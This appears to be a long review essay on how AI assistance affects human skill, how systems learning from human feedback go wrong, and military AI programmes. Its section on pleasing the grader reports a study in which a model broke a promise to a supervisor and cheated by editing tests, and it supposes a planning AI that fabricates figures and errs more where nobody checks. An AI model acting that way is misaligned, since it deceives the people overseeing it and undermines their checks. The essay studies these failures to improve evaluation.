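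*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) describes an apparent fall in top chess players' errors, as measured by a chess program, and attributes it to how much they learn from such programs. It also reports one expert's view that some players used the newer programs the wrong way and got nothing from them.

These comparisons over time had no control group that went without computers, so other changes in training could have contributed to the improvement. Some of it may come from memorising the openings the computer plays most often. Even so, the Go results make it hard to argue that working with a much stronger machine must reduce human skill.

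AI can also help ordinary learners, at least compared with having no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help, and the difference between ChatGPT's help and human-written help wasn't statistically significant. The Turkish students without AI, by contrast, had textbooks and notes, which worked as well as the AI tutor. Almost any help may look good compared with none, so an army that already has good instructors should compare an AI course with their teaching.

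### When the help arrives

A professional Go player chooses every move alone and finds out from the computer afterwards which choices were bad, while a student copying from a chatbot gets the answer before making any decision. This difference in timing would explain much of the contrast between the two, but professionals also differ from schoolchildren in talent and motivation.

In a fairer comparison, Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues gave chess-club members a training app for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that all 216 participants had at least a year of training and about half were 18 or younger. Everyone got the same automatic tips from the AI, and one group could also ask for help that revealed the solution, as Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview*. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, according to Knowledge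 at Wharton.

This is strong evidence because the two groups differed in only one feature of the app, which gave people more help. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players knew they were relying on it too much but went on to use it more. Telling soldiers to ask for help sparingly may therefore do little unless the system or the instructor also limits it. The experiment doesn't show whether the automatic tips were better than ordinary practice, since both groups had them.

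Reviewing mistakes afterwards may be more useful than getting help along the way. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined 3,000 people who played on the chess website Lichess and sometimes had a program analyse their games. How accurately they later played against other people had no clear relationship with the total number of games they analysed, but it did with the number of losses they analysed, in one of two statistical models. This is weak support, because people who choose to study their losses may be keener to improve anyway.

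None of these trials varied only whether people tried a problem before or after seeing the AI's answer. The programmers who learned the most had the AI write the code first and questioned it afterwards, but there were only two of them. So people may not always need to try first, provided they then work through the answer. An inexpensive trial could test this by giving two groups of trainees the same AI answers, one group before they try each problem and the other after.

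Feedback during practice isn't enough either. The AI tutor in the Turkish trial told students whether their answers were right and explained their mistakes, but they did no better in the exam than students who had used textbooks. The tutor kept offering hints until many of them reached the answer, so they may have had little practice at solving problems alone when they got stuck, as the exam required.

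### How much unaided practice, and of what kind

People who sometimes work without the machine should keep more of their skill, but these trials don't show how often they need to do so. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If their skill declined, that much unaided practice didn't prevent the decline. But the drop may have had some other cause, in which case the study isn't evidence that they practiced too little. To find the right amount, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of unaided work and test them all in the same way.

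The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. This lets them practise controlling the plane by hand, but the flight director still shows them which way to steer. Casner and colleagues judge that it probably isn't enough to maintain their skill at reading the instruments, and it gives them no practice at navigating. None of the 16 practised navigating without the flight management computer, a task on which they made many mistakes.

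An image analyst could make the same mistake by drawing outlines by hand around vehicles that software has already found. That would count as manual work in the training record, but the analyst would get no practice at finding vehicles. Trainees have to practice a skill with the part of the system that normally performs it switched off.

The pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when the readings went wrong in the simulator. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. If so, soldiers who always practise with the same broken data link might learn to cope with that failure but not with others.

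### From these trials to military work

In both colonoscopy and drone surveillance, a person watches video for something small while software marks possible finds. A doctor can send a growth to the laboratory and usually learns what it was, but an analyst may never find out whether a shape under a tree was a launcher. Analysts may find it harder to maintain their skill with less feedback on their judgement, although no trial described here tested that.

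Finding a route on foot is the task most like the pilots' navigation. Soldiers who have relied on satellite navigation for years might still use a map and compass correctly but lose track of their position, much as the pilots operated the radio equipment but missed the next step. Testing only whether they can take a bearing wouldn't reveal this, so they would need to complete a whole route.

Shooting with a computerised sight is more like hand-flying, so an experienced soldier's basic skill might survive long use of the sight, though a little weaker. Casner and colleagues warn that their result assumes pilots first learned to fly by hand properly, so it gives no reason to expect the same of recruits who train with such a sight from the first day.

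Planning with a language model most resembles the programmers' tasks, because the AI can produce a complete answer that the person must understand in order to check. Planners who hand the work to the AI would miss the same chance to learn from errors. They would also have fewer signs that anything was wrong, because faulty code often fails within seconds, while a faulty plan may look fine until the operation begins.

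These trials are also short compared with a military career. The programmers worked with AI for about half an hour, the students for parts of four lessons, and the chess players for 12 weeks. The pilots had flown with automation for years, but Casner and colleagues tested them only once. No one measured how long people took to regain a lost skill, so an army can't use these trials to work out whether it needs a week of refresher training before a deployment or several months.

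Armies that run such tests will also have to make sure the unaided group does not use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different group of workers and used screen recordings to check compliance. Soldiers who use an assistant every day may be just as reluctant to give it up for a test, especially if the result affects their rating.

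## Studies of machines that learn from the people who use them

Those trials measured the effects on people. When an AI system also learns from its users, researchers need to test the system too, because it can learn their mistakes as well as their skills.

### Four ways to teach a machine

Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, sort teaching methods by how much control the person keeps:

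- With demonstrations, the person does the whole task. The program then adjusts its parameters until its own action in each recorded situation is as close as possible to the person's.
- With corrections, the system does the task and the person takes over when something is about to go wrong. The program adds the person's actions to its examples and trains again, much as US Army Cyber Command's agents do.
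- With ratings, the system does the task and the person only scores it. The program learns to predict the scores and chooses the actions with the highest predictions.

Systems can also learn from logged decisions, such as a record of which suggested routes a headquarters accepted. Logging requires no extra effort from users, but the logs are hard to interpret. A staff officer who accepts a route may have studied it or may have been in a hurry, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

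Waytowich and colleagues, two of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed using the methods in sequence. The person first demonstrates the task, then corrects the system, then only rates its performance, and finally the system trains alone with a scoring rule derived from what the person did. This saves effort, but a soldier who teaches a machine this way gets less and less practice at the task.

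### Bowling and landing a drone

In an earlier study from the laboratory, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people watched a program play Atari *Bowling* and scored its play as it went along. People tended to wait until the pins fell before giving a score, which made it unclear which action the score referred to. The program therefore applied each score to everything it had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 decisions at 20 frames a second. It also stored all the scores, about 1,000 per session, and trained on them repeatedly.

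After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine programs played better than the people who had trained them. Programs that learned only from the game's score learned nothing useful in that time. People could evidently judge a throw better than they could make one, so a machine that learns from their ratings can become better than its teacher, which is usually not possible for a machine that copies demonstrations.

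Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested the first two stages of the cycle. Four people taught a simulated drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform on a vehicle. They used demonstrations alone, corrections alone, or demonstrations followed by an equal number of corrections. After 20 training flights, each program flew 100 unaided landings. Corrections alone did worst. The combined method succeeded 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone, and used about 38% fewer recorded human actions.

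Corrections help because a good pilot's demonstrations rarely include trouble. A program that has seen only smooth approaches has no example to follow once it drifts off course, and the person who takes over supplies one. The size of the gain is uncertain because only four people took part. The method also needs someone who watches constantly and recognises trouble early. A pilot who has lost that skill would presumably supply fewer and worse corrections, which could eventually make the machine worse too. Neither experiment retested the people afterwards.

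### Raters whose standards change

Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory later ran a much larger experiment, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people with no training in the tasks rated programs that played bowling, searched a maze for treasure or chased an opponent through one. They rated continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the program added their ratings to the game's points. With ten minutes of ratings, success rates were up to 30% higher than for the same learning method without ratings.

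Meanwhile, a second program learned to predict each person's ratings, and after ten minutes it took over as the rater. This spares the person a tiring job, but the system then goes on training on predicted ratings that nobody corrects. The game's own points still counted in these experiments, which limited how far bad predictions could mislead the system, but a planning assistant may have no equivalent to those points.

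Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the same 50 people's ratings in *Pref-GUIDE* and found a problem with the copies. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen think people reward exploration early in training and later expect results. If so, this is co-adaptation, because the ratings change the machine and the machine's progress changes the ratings.

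In an invented example, a rater gives wandering around the maze +0.5 in the first minute and −0.3 in the ninth. A program that predicts scores directly will predict about +0.1, which matches neither score. Ji and Chen instead compare only actions within the same five seconds, and ignore small differences. The early ratings then show that wandering is better than standing still, and the later ones show that heading for the treasure is better than wandering, so the two sets of ratings don't conflict.

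This worked well with the 15 raters who had scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation. With all 50, it did slightly worse than the original method in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate model of each rater and combined the 50 models by voting, which gave the best results overall. In both maze games, the voting version beat scoring rules that experts had designed by hand.

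An army could use a similar vote to keep a machine from overfitting to one instructor. But voting cancels only the mistakes that raters make independently. If 50 analysts see the machine's answer before giving their own, they may all make the same mistake.

### How errors hide in the labels

In an invented example of feedback contamination, a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Operators check a random 30% of the labels and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. They never change a correct label, and the system stores every unchecked label as if a person had approved it.

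The operators see 30 of the 100 errors and correct 24. The other 76 errors stay in the record, so 7.6% of the stored labels are wrong. The classifier disagrees with those labels only on the 24 corrected images, so scoring it against them gives an accuracy of 97.6%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

| Outputs checked | True accuracy | Errors in stored labels | Classifier's apparent accuracy | Apparent accuracy of a perfect model |
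|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 90% | 7.6% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.2% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| None | 90% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |

When checking falls to 10%, perhaps because of automation bias, the apparent accuracy rises to 99.2% although nothing has improved. As the last column shows, a flawless replacement would score below the old model. It would disagree with the stored labels wherever the old model's errors remain, so a buyer who used those labels as an answer key would reject it.

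Retraining on such labels can improve a model. A new version that reproduced the labels exactly would cut the error rate from 10% to 7.6%. But if each retraining also adds new errors in 2% of cases, for instance because the enemy has changed its camouflage, the result depends on how many outputs the operators check. If they check 30%, the error rate settles at about 8.3%. If they check 10%, it reaches about 18% after ten rounds and climbs towards 25%. Once the error rate settles, the operators correct as many errors as each retraining adds, so the apparent accuracy is 98% in both cases.

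Real operators may catch more or fewer errors than this. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that people labelling opinions in tweets stayed critical of suggestions from a model that didn't change. It warns that they may be less critical when the model keeps updating to match their own labels, which could amplify their biases. The evidence for this was mixed, and one person accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted more.

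### Accurate records that mislead

A related problem arises in hospitals even when every record is correct. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign will deteriorate unless someone treats them. A model flags these patients, doctors treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. If developers retrain the model on those records, it will learn that the sign carries a 10% risk and may stop flagging these patients. If it does, doctors who rely on the model will stop treating them early, and 40 will deteriorate again.

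Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, point out that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the data that later models learn from. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that the old score affects outcomes through the treatment it prompts, so a new score fitted to those outcomes gives the wrong risks once it replaces the old one. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

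Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, simulated the effect with data from 130,000 patients. The model's performance fell severely after retraining, even when doctors used it fairly little. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, adds that using one model can also harm models that predict other outcomes. For example, a sepsis model that works prevents some deaths, which distorts the data for any later model that predicts death.

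Convoy planning could go wrong in the same way. If a model marks a road as dangerous and convoys avoid it, the record will show no ambushes there. A retrained model might then recommend the road. A separate model trained on the same record to forecast vehicle losses would underestimate them.

The severe decline at Mount Sinai happened in a simulation, so it shows what retraining can do under assumed rates of use. There is less evidence from deployed systems. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied a model that developers retrained after clinicians had begun to use it, and suggests leaving out outcomes that the model may have influenced. The drawback is that a warning system most influences the dangerous cases, which are also the most important for it to learn from.

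### Models trained on other models' output

Feedback is most direct when a model trains on output that nobody has corrected. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of language models on text written by earlier versions. The models lost rare material first, and then their output got worse overall. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers could avoid this by keeping the original human data and adding the generated data to it. Both groups ran computer experiments without users.

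Rare cases can disappear from training data by chance. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an unusual type of launcher, a random set of 1,000 generated examples has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a set without the launcher can't learn that it exists, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. An army that trains new models on reports drafted by old ones should therefore keep its older, human-written reports.

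### Keeping some data independent

The simplest protection is to test the model against labels from people who haven't seen its output. A small set can be enough. In the illustration above, 200 images labelled this way would give an accuracy estimate of about 90%, give or take four points, which is enough to show that the apparent 97.6% is wrong.

Units should also record which outputs somebody checked and which decisions the system assisted. The operators in the illustration checked 300 images and corrected 24, or 8%. If they know from separate tests that they catch 80% of errors, they can divide 8% by 0.8 to get the true error rate of 10%. Without a record of what they checked, they would have to divide the 24 corrections by all 1,000 images, which would make the error rate look like 2.4%.

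This calculation works only if operators choose what to check at random. If a model influences what they check, the record needs another correction. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studied models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Once a doctor skips a test, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the alerts, so that doctors still order some of those tests, and giving these results more weight. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance.

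The equivalent for drone images would be to send an analyst one in 20 of the images that the software has filtered out as empty. Each would count as 20 in the accuracy estimate. This would take some of the analyst's time, but nobody would have to withhold a warning.

### Learning to please the grader

Independent labels show whether a system's answers are right, but not why it gives them. Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually an automated program) scores each output and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model that has learned to do the task and one that has learned to get a high score behave identically, so training can't separate them. Their behavior differs only when the grader's scores differ from what the developers intended.

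In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model has learned about its grader's preferences. In one example, a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number.

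To measure reward-seeking, researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each tends to write code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents give users a different preference because a model that had read only about the grader might adopt the grader's preferred style on the assumption that users liked it too.

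Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. They then tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
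|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

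This evidence comes from experiments on real models, not from systems in use. The evidence of growth over time comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the growth was weaker in some tests than in others. The invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. But the problem doesn't seem confined to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of its newer model Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the instructions never mentioned grading.

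### When the grader is a busy instructor

That study used automated graders, so applying its findings to a human instructor takes some inference. The mechanism requires only that scores shape the system and sometimes reward the wrong thing. Both are likely when an instructor has two minutes to mark each plan.

Suppose an AI system drafts supply plans and the fuel figures for one unit are missing. It could point out the gap or fill in a plausible number. An instructor who skims will probably give the complete-looking plan a higher mark. After enough such marks, training will favour made-up figures, although no instructor wanted them. A system that learns from ratings can surpass its teacher, as the bowling programs did, but it can just as easily get better at making errors the teacher doesn't notice.

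Reward-seeking also invalidates calculations based on random checks if the system can tell which outputs somebody will examine. Suppose instructors mark only the plans written during exercises, which make up 30% of the total. The system could make errors in 2% of those plans and about 13% of the others, so the instructors would see an error rate of 2% when the overall rate was 10%.

An instructor with limited time would therefore do better to mark a few plans thoroughly than to skim them all, and to pick them at random from routine work as well as from exercises. The instructor should give credit for pointing out missing information, and should keep some checks out of the training data, because a system trained on every check can learn to pass them without getting better at planning.

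## Military exercises and programmes

US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its opponents, trains AI agents by checking and correcting their work. It created Task Force Lexington for this in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that within about 45 days, the team of eight to ten service members and civilians had built and trained agents that could follow human workflows.

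### How Task Force Lexington trains an agent

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, has described the process at several events. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), published by the organiser of one of them, gives the basic sequence in his words, and other reports add the later steps:

1. The agent gets a work role that already exists for people, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who looks for signs of an intruder on individual computers).
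2. The task force trains it to the standard that people in that role must meet. Like them, the agent has a job qualification record, and TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reports that it needs approval before its first mission.
3. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where its mistakes can't reach the real network.
4. It moves on to the Army's network, where people check its work. When it makes an error, they teach it the right way and it retrains.
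5. As it improves, the task force loosens the limits on what it may do.
6. A governance board inside the command decides whether it may do a task unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

By August 2026, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", as well as agents that play attackers. By October, the task force had planned a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. Eubank said that month that a person was still involved in all the work.

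The design is cautious. Each agent has a narrow task, makes its first mistakes where they do no harm, and gets more freedom only after people have watched it for a while. The corrections also show the agent how to recover from bad situations, which helped the drone-landing programs in the experiment by Goecks and colleagues.

The human standard may be too easy for an agent to meet, though, because it relies on tests short enough for people to sit. An examiner who sees a person do 20 tasks well can usually assume that they will manage similar ones. AI models are less predictable, and an agent that does 20 tasks without a mistake could still have a true error rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). It would have to do about 300 without a mistake to show that the rate was below 1%. An agent could sit a test that long and repeat it after every retraining.

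A retrained agent also differs somewhat from the one that qualified, and it might make errors in kinds of output that an analyst hasn't learned to check. In these accounts, Eubank doesn't say whether retraining changes the model's parameters or only its instructions, or whether the agent has to qualify again.

### What the command has not published

Eubank has said little about results. In October he told an audience that no agents "have strayed to this point", Lawrence reports, and that one agent could do six months of an officer's work in two days. Neither statement includes an error rate. An agent can stay within its limits and still miss an intruder, and the people checking its work can miss it too.

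There are no published figures for the analysts' unaided skill either. Eubank says the limits on agents come from what people have learned over years of running and defending networks. If agents take over most of that work, the command may eventually have fewer people who can write such limits or recognise an agent's mistake. The command held a training event in September to teach its staff what AI can and can't do, but general knowledge of AI won't maintain their skill at finding intruders.

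Other AI tools might reduce practice in less obvious ways. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a planned pilot in which AI would send each task to the right expert as quickly as possible. This might get work done sooner but leave junior analysts with fewer of the difficult tasks they need to become experts.

The shared standard makes all this fairly easy to measure. The command could test analysts and agents on the same recorded intrusions, each working alone, and repeat the test with new recordings every six months. That would give it two of the three scores it needs, and testing them together would give it the third.

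### Plans for less supervision

The command expects to give agents more freedom. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying in April 2026 that AI is "not just about augmenting the human". Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame with executives from 14 technology firms, the Army began considering a "risk continuum" policy, under which agents might get more autonomy in wartime. Analysts would then first work with the least supervised agents during a war, when they have the least time to learn how those agents behave. Exercises should therefore include runs in which agents have their wartime level of autonomy, with time afterwards to review what the agents did.

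Another of the command's programmes, ECHOTRIBBLE, would go much further by using agents to find and disable targets on opponents' computer systems. The programme is at an early stage, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), adds that the software must work with "minimal human oversight" and report back as little as possible, to stay hidden.

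Lexington's training method would be hard to use with such agents. People can't correct an action they never see, so the agents would have to learn almost everything in the sandbox. The sandbox would also have to resemble a foreign network that the Army may know little about.

The Intercept quoted three critics of ECHOTRIBBLE. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called this kind of system "incredibly dangerous" because of the ways current AI is known to fail. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, worried that an agent might go through a bystander's system, such as a water utility's, to reach its target and damage the bystander's system in the process. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise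 a bad idea. The command didn't answer The Intercept's questions about safeguards.

These criticisms suggest what Lexington's qualification tests should include, though they aren't evidence that its agents have done anything wrong. The tests could include tasks where the quickest way to reach the goal involves a system that is off limits, or where the right response is to stop and ask. A test written for people might omit such tasks because examiners assume a recruit wouldn't shut down a water utility.

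### AI as a basic part of cyber training

The Pentagon also plans to train its cyber staff to use AI. Mark Gorak, a senior official responsible for the plan, announced it in November 2026, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The training will be required for all cybersecurity roles, in a workforce of about 240,000 that is 24,000 people short.

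*179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes Army training with AI in early 2026 on defending the networks that support deployments and medical care.

Gorak also wants to choose recruits by how well they do the job, regardless of their education or experience. Candidates would work under a strict time limit on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice and testing. They could use AI, and Gorak suggested that they wouldn't finish in 30 minutes without it.

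This would probably predict job performance better than a CV does, because employees will have AI too. But it scores the candidate and the assistant together, so a candidate who understands the network and one who just follows the assistant's suggestions could get the same mark, at least until the assistant is wrong. The Pentagon could tell them apart by adding a short part without AI and another in which the assistant's answer contains a planted error. As with Shen and Tamkin's programmers, finding errors may be the skill that recruits who learned with AI are most likely to lack.

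### Battle managers and their software

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The participants were air battle managers, who work out which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the crews in the third experiment included junior and senior operators, some of them from the Canadian and British air forces.

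Six companies and one military team built the software for each of the last two experiments. In DASH 2, developers watched crews work by hand, then designed tools and revised them over two weeks. At the end, crews with the tools competed against crews without them. The table combines figures from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account of DASH 3.

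| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a whole course of action |
| Time, people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | Software about as accurate as people | 48% of people's options valid, 97% for the best software |

The times for the software don't include the time a person would need to read its output. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A crew that spent five seconds on each option would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than crews took by hand. In practice a crew would look at only the first few, so the result would depend on how well the software ranked the options.

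The quality figures compare the best tools (97%) with people's typical performance (48%), which favours the tools. Henley doesn't give the average tool's score or say who judged the plans. The gap is so wide that the best tools probably did produce better plans on these problems. But neither percentage measures how crews performed with the software, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether crews improved the software's plans or made them worse.

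Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, gave a more cautious account of the second experiment than the one in the official article. He told The War Zone that the software's options weren't always workable. For example, he said, it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

### Learning to trust the planner

In DASH 3, operators' trust rose as they used the tools. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant, was sceptical at first but came to see the software's plans as a good starting point, and estimated that some were about 80% of a solution. This was calibrated reliance only if she and the others would also have recognised a bad plan and not relied on it. The organisers reported no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), so crews may have had little practice at rejecting them.

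DASH 3 also couldn't properly test whether software had got better at allowing for weather. The simulation didn't fully model weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. To train and measure crews' reliance on the software, the organisers could plant some bad recommendations, including a few that ignore cloud, and tell the crews afterwards which ones they were.

None of the official accounts mentions retesting participants weeks or months later, or asking crews to plan by hand once they were used to the software. Air Force researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but the Department of War's article gives no figures from it. DASH therefore offers no evidence of lasting learning or of deskilling.

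### When the crew and the tools both improve

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several companies' tools in a larger experiment called MASH. Developers sat behind the operators and changed the software as they got feedback. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that crews submitted more and better plans in the second week. Adam Sochia, an Air Force captain, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The Air Force was still analysing the data when it spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

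By the second week, the crews had practised for a week and the software had changed, so either could have caused the improvement. The organisers could have separated the two effects by saving a copy of the first week's software and having the crews use it again in the second. Suppose the crews produced 10 usable plans an hour in the first week, then 18 in the second with the updated software and 14 with the saved copy. Four of the eight extra plans would come from what the crews had learned about the tools or the scenario, and the other four from the updates.

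MASH also used a single interface for every company's tools. This makes the tools easier to learn but hides any change from one program to another. If one company's program tends to fail to account for fuel and another's for cloud, a crew needs to know which it is using. The interface could display the program's name and version, with a short list of its known weaknesses.

A later DASH experiment in 2026 measured crews with and without the companies' tools and showed operators and developers the results immediately after each run. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures, but describes the measurements as tracking how the process ran. Fast feedback should help crews learn, but if it mainly covers speed, they may learn to accept recommendations sooner, whether or not the recommendations have improved.

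### Pilots and AI-flown aircraft

After the AlphaDogfight trial, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved AI pilots from simulators into real aircraft through its Air Combat Evolution programme, which also studied pilots' trust in AI. In flights at the University of Iowa that DARPA described in 2021, two pilots sat in a small jet. The front pilot carried out an AI program's commands by hand, so the program seemed to the rear pilot to be flying. While the rear pilot worked on a separate battle-management task, researchers recorded that pilot's physical signs of stress and how often they looked up to check on the aircraft.

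This is a good way to measure trust, because it records what pilots do as well as what they say. But a pilot who looks up less often might have learned when the program is reliable, or might have stopped paying attention. Researchers could find out which by having the program make mistakes at planned moments. This is safe as long as another pilot holds the controls.

A pilot can also trust a system too little. The War Zone mentions DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article doesn't say whether he was right.

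The programme's best-known aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies. DARPA said its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't have to take over, and officials didn't disclose who won.

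Test pilots can cope with such frequent changes because their job is to study each new version and expect surprises. Squadron pilots have less time for this. After an important update, they might need a briefing on what the aircraft now does differently, then a simulator flight that includes the new behaviour. DARPA's figures measure how fast engineers could change the software, but not the time pilots would need to adjust.

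The same need will arise with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. In 2025, the Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use the jets before they reach ordinary squadrons. This gives operators a chance to influence the aircraft while companies are still developing them.

The Air Force keeps the software that carries out the mission separate from the aircraft, so that it can install another company's program. After such a change, an aircraft that a pilot knows well could behave differently. Pilots might learn how it now behaves faster if they sometimes took the uncrewed aircraft's role in a simulator, as Nikolaidis and Shah's volunteers did with their robot. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published any test of how working with these aircraft affects pilots' own skills.

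### Programmes outside the United States

Armed forces elsewhere have published less, but Sweden has a close equivalent to the X-62A flights. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times with an AI program called Centaur. On the third flight, Centaur faced another real Gripen. A pilot was on board throughout and could take control. The companies' reports, like those on the X-62A, mainly describe what the program could do.

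The Dutch rescue experiments at TNO used questions to measure what people had learned about a simulated robot. A trial that put the same questions to pilots in the Swedish aircraft would show whether they can predict what a real AI program will do next.

### How exercises could measure learning

Exercises can reveal problems that laboratory experiments would miss. The participants are professionals doing a version of their own job under time pressure, and the scenario in the later DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement partway through. Battle managers can recognise that a weapon won't work through cloud, which student volunteers probably couldn't do. Developers can then fix the problem within days.

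A two-week exercise is too short to detect a slow loss of skill, though. If battle managers lost 1% of their skill each week, they would be only 2% worse by the end of the exercise, which nobody would notice. After a year they would be about 40% worse.

Crews that work by hand first have had more practice by the time they get the tools. The organisers can correct for this by having half the crews start with the tools and then switch. They also need several crews per tool, because a good crew can do well even with a mediocre tool.

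Nearly all the figures come from people responsible for the programmes. Colonel John Ohlund, who supplied DASH's main results, directs the team that leads it, and Eubank commands the unit whose agents he describes. The figures may all be accurate, and Claude's comments show that insiders can be frank about faults. But a sponsor can publish the best tools' score and leave out the average, and outsiders can't check the other figures without the data.

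The largest gap in the DASH experiments would be easy to fill, because the Air Force already measures crews without the tools. It could invite the crews back three months later to solve ten new problems by hand, give the same problems to similar battle managers who had never used the software, and see whether the proportion of valid plans had risen or fallen from 48%.

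## Accident records and surveys of operators

Exercises rarely test what a crew does when an automated system is badly wrong and live missiles are ready to fire. Accident inquiries reconstruct such moments from recorded data and interviews. One well-documented case involves Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### How Patriot came to fire on friendly aircraft

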